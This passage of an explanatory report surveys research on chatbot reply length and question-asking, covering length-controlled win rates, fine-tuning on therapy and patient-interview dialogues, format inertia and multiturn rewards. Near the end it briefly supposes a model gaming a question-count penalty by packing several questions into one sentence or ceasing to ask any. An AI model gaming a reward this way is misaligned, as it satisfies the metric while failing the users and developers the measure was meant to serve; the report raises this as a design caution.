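The logistic function is the same as σ above. The "model" term describes how much better or worse the tested model is than the baseline, and the "instruction" term allows for some requests suiting one model more than the other. The middle term describes the effect of length, and φ sets its strength. The tanh function flattens out for large differences, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the tenth. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the middle term to zero and recalculate the probability.

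Suppose a model is slightly better than the baseline, with a model term of 0.2, but its reply is one standard deviation shorter. If φ is 1 and the instruction term is zero, the length term is tanh(−1), or −0.76. The model's uncorrected probability of winning is logistic(0.2 − 0.76), or 36%. Without the length term, it is logistic(0.2), or 55%.

With this adjustment, GPT-4 Turbo's results ranged only from 41.9% with the concise instruction to 51.6% with the detailed one. Concise replies still lost eight points, perhaps because some bias remained or because they omitted something useful.

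Yuan and colleagues' results show that a plain win rate can mislead in either direction. For Llama 3 8B, training on length limits shortened the average reply by 30 words. The plain win rate fell from 7.8% to 7.2%, but the length-controlled rate rose from 13.9% to 15.7%. For Llama 2 70B Chat, the average reply grew by 24 words, and the plain rate rose slightly while the length-controlled rate fell from 23.3% to 20.5%. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless say the method causes no loss of performance on this test.

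Developers can still game the adjusted rate. Yuan and colleagues moved one model's adjusted rate between 23% and 29% by changing only the length limit. The rate also doesn't reward brevity. A model that matches the baseline's quality in half the words scores 50%, the same as one that matches it at the same length. Developers should therefore report average length alongside the adjusted rate.

### Learning from dialogues

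Fine-tuning on whole conversations can change both the length of replies and the number of questions, because the model learns how much a counsellor or doctor normally puts into one turn. In the 2023 psychiatric study, the fine-tuned chatbot's turns were about a quarter as long as those of the prompted chatbots.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DiaCBT*, created a dataset for cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people examine and change unhelpful thoughts. They had GPT-4o mini write conversations similar to real training transcripts. Trained annotators then edited the generated conversations and rejected about a quarter of the segments. In the resulting 540 sessions, the therapist's messages average 23.5 tokens. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these sessions and compared it with the same model only prompted to act as a therapist. Each version talked to 140 simulated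 clients.

| Average per conversation | Prompted only | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot turns | 6.72 | 12.05 |
| Length of a chatbot turn | 61.15 | 31.13 |
| Chatbot text in total (estimate) | 411 | 375 |
| Questions | 4.46 | 9.04 |
| Questions that invite detail | 2.75 | 7.41 |
| Questions per turn (estimate) | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Zhou and colleagues describe the lengths as word counts, but the table of results gives no unit, and elsewhere they count tokens. The halving holds in either unit. They also don't say whether the number of questions is per conversation, but it probably is, since nine questions would hardly fit into a 31-word message.

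The client read less per turn but only about 9% less overall, because the number of turns nearly doubled. Questions per turn rose slightly with fine-tuning because the prompted model had often given general advice instead of asking. Fewer questions therefore don't explain the fine-tuned model's shorter turns, but the average doesn't show how often it asked two questions at once.

An automatic judge found that 77% of the fine-tuned model's conversations reached their goal, up from 44%. Zhou and colleagues count the longer conversations as another improvement, although they describe the number of turns as a measure of efficiency. More turns may suit therapy, where clients should reach their own conclusions, but not a repair service. Because the clients were simulated, the study can't show whether people would stay for all twelve turns. It also didn't test a prompt asking for short messages,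 which might have achieved much of the reduction in length with almost no effort.

### Well-formed questions that add nothing

A model trained on dialogues also learns how long conversations usually last, and may handle unusually long ones badly. *Format Inertia* (Lim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found this problem in chatbots that question patients before an appointment. Forty doctors produced about 8,000 conversations with a simulated patient, and almost 70% of them had only four to six turns. Models fine-tuned on these conversations asked correctly formatted questions, but increasingly repeated earlier ones late in a long interview. The researchers called this failure format inertia.

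To address this, they trained on equal numbers of conversations of each length. The rarest length was 12 turns, with 111 conversations, so they randomly chose 111 of each length from 4 to 12 turns, 999 in all. The table shows the results for Gemma 3 4B. A question counted as useful if a language model judged that it would bring out new information for a diagnosis. Medical experts checked 240 of these judgements and largely agreed.

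| Training data | Correct format | Useful questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.1% | 87.2% |
| 1,000 conversations, mostly short | 96.0% | 82.4% |
| 8,000 conversations, mostly short | 96.6% | 81.1% |
| 999 conversations, evenly spread | 96.7% | 89.1% |

At those rates, a 12-turn interview would contain about 2.3 useless questions after training on all 8,000 conversations and 1.3 after training on the balanced set. Two larger versions of Gemma and a small Qwen model showed the same pattern.

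The results suggest that performance depends on the share of long conversations in the training data, a slightly different cause from the lack of exposure to them that Lim and colleagues blame. The full set of 8,000 included every 12-turn conversation in the balanced set, and at least as many of every other length, yet the model trained on it did worse than the one trained on the balanced set. An operator who has only a few long conversations may therefore do better by discarding short ones than by collecting more of everything. Longer interviews also tend to involve more complicated patients, so some of the benefit may come from the greater variety of cases.

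Lim and colleagues saw the same failure in a medical service in South Korea. After the eighth turn of one 15-turn consultation, the chatbot began repeating questions about when the symptoms had started and where the pain was. Counting questions per turn would not have revealed this, because a pointless question counts the same as a good one.

### Rewards that look past the next message

A model trained to imitate doctors or therapists learns what they typically ask, but not whether a question is worth the user's effort. To address this, Zhang, Knox and Choi ranked replies by how many simulated users ended up with the right answer.

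Zhang, Knox and Choi account for the user's extra effort only by preferring a direct answer when it ties with a question. A question that helps one more user in five is still preferred, even though the other four have to answer it without benefit. This may partly explain why the trained models asked questions so much more often. The study measured correct answers and the number of turns, but its simulated users couldn't provide evidence on time spent or satisfaction.

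*CollabLLM* (2025) extends the idea to several turns. For each possible reply, software simulates how the rest of the conversation might go and scores the whole conversation against the user's goal. The reply's "multiturn-aware reward" is based on these scores. Fine-tuning favours replies that lead to better conversations, including questions that look unhelpful when judged alone.

How well a reward for the whole conversation works depends on what its score includes. Suppose, with invented figures, that answering at once succeeds in 50% of simulated conversations, asking one question first succeeds in 80%, and asking three at once succeeds in 85%. If only success counts, the model learns to ask three. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the scores become 0.50, 0.75 and 0.70, and the model learns to ask one. The penalty should be based on how often real users skip questions or leave.

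### Training directly on questions per turn

Zhou and colleagues, Lim and colleagues, and Zhang, Knox and Choi all changed how models ask questions, but none of them trained directly on the number of questions per turn. Lim and colleagues came closest, with a required format of one question followed by two to five possible answers. Fine-tuning on a thousand conversations was enough to raise compliance from 36% to 96%, but they didn't check whether a single question covered several things.

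A developer could adapt the method for length limits to limit questions. They would take real interview turns with three questions, write versions that ask only the first, and mark those versions as better whenever the prompt says to ask one question at a time. Other comparisons, where the prompt lacks that rule or two questions naturally belong together, would teach the model when asking two is acceptable. Alternatively, the developer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each question after the first.

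Either approach could cause bias substitution. A model penalised for question marks could pack several questions into one sentence, as it can when the limit is set in a prompt, or stop asking questions altogether. The penalty should therefore count each separate thing the user is asked, and the developer should check how much of the necessary information the chatbot still collects.

### Cost and durability compared with prompting

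Changing a prompt takes minutes, and the operator can undo it at once. Fine-tuning needs data, computing time and new tests, though the computing can be modest. Zhou and colleagues used one graphics processor and LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original model unchanged. Good training dialogues usually cost more than the computing, because an expert has to write or check them. Yuan and colleagues avoided most of that cost by adding length limits to existing ratings.

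A larger model may do nearly as well with prompting alone. In Lim and colleagues' tests, GPT-4.1 mini followed the format 90.6% of the time and asked useful questions 88.0% of the time without fine-tuning, close to the best result for the fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model. Fine-tuning makes more sense for an operator who needs a small model, perhaps to keep medical records on a clinic's own computers or to handle many conversations cheaply.

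A habit learned in fine-tuning should last longer in a conversation than a rule in the system prompt, because it doesn't depend on an instruction thousands of words back. However, none of these studies compared the two over long conversations, and format inertia shows that fine-tuned models can also get worse in later turns. An operator who changes models has to repeat the fine-tuning, although they can reuse the dialogues, while a prompt may need only small edits.

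Fine-tuning and prompting can also be combined. If a model has been trained to obey length limits in the prompt, the operator can change the limit from 40 words to 60 by editing the prompt, whereas a model trained to write 40-word messages would need retraining. For most operators, it makes sense to try a prompt and automatic checks first and to keep the conversations in which they fail. Those conversations, once corrected by hand, are good training data if fine-tuning is needed.
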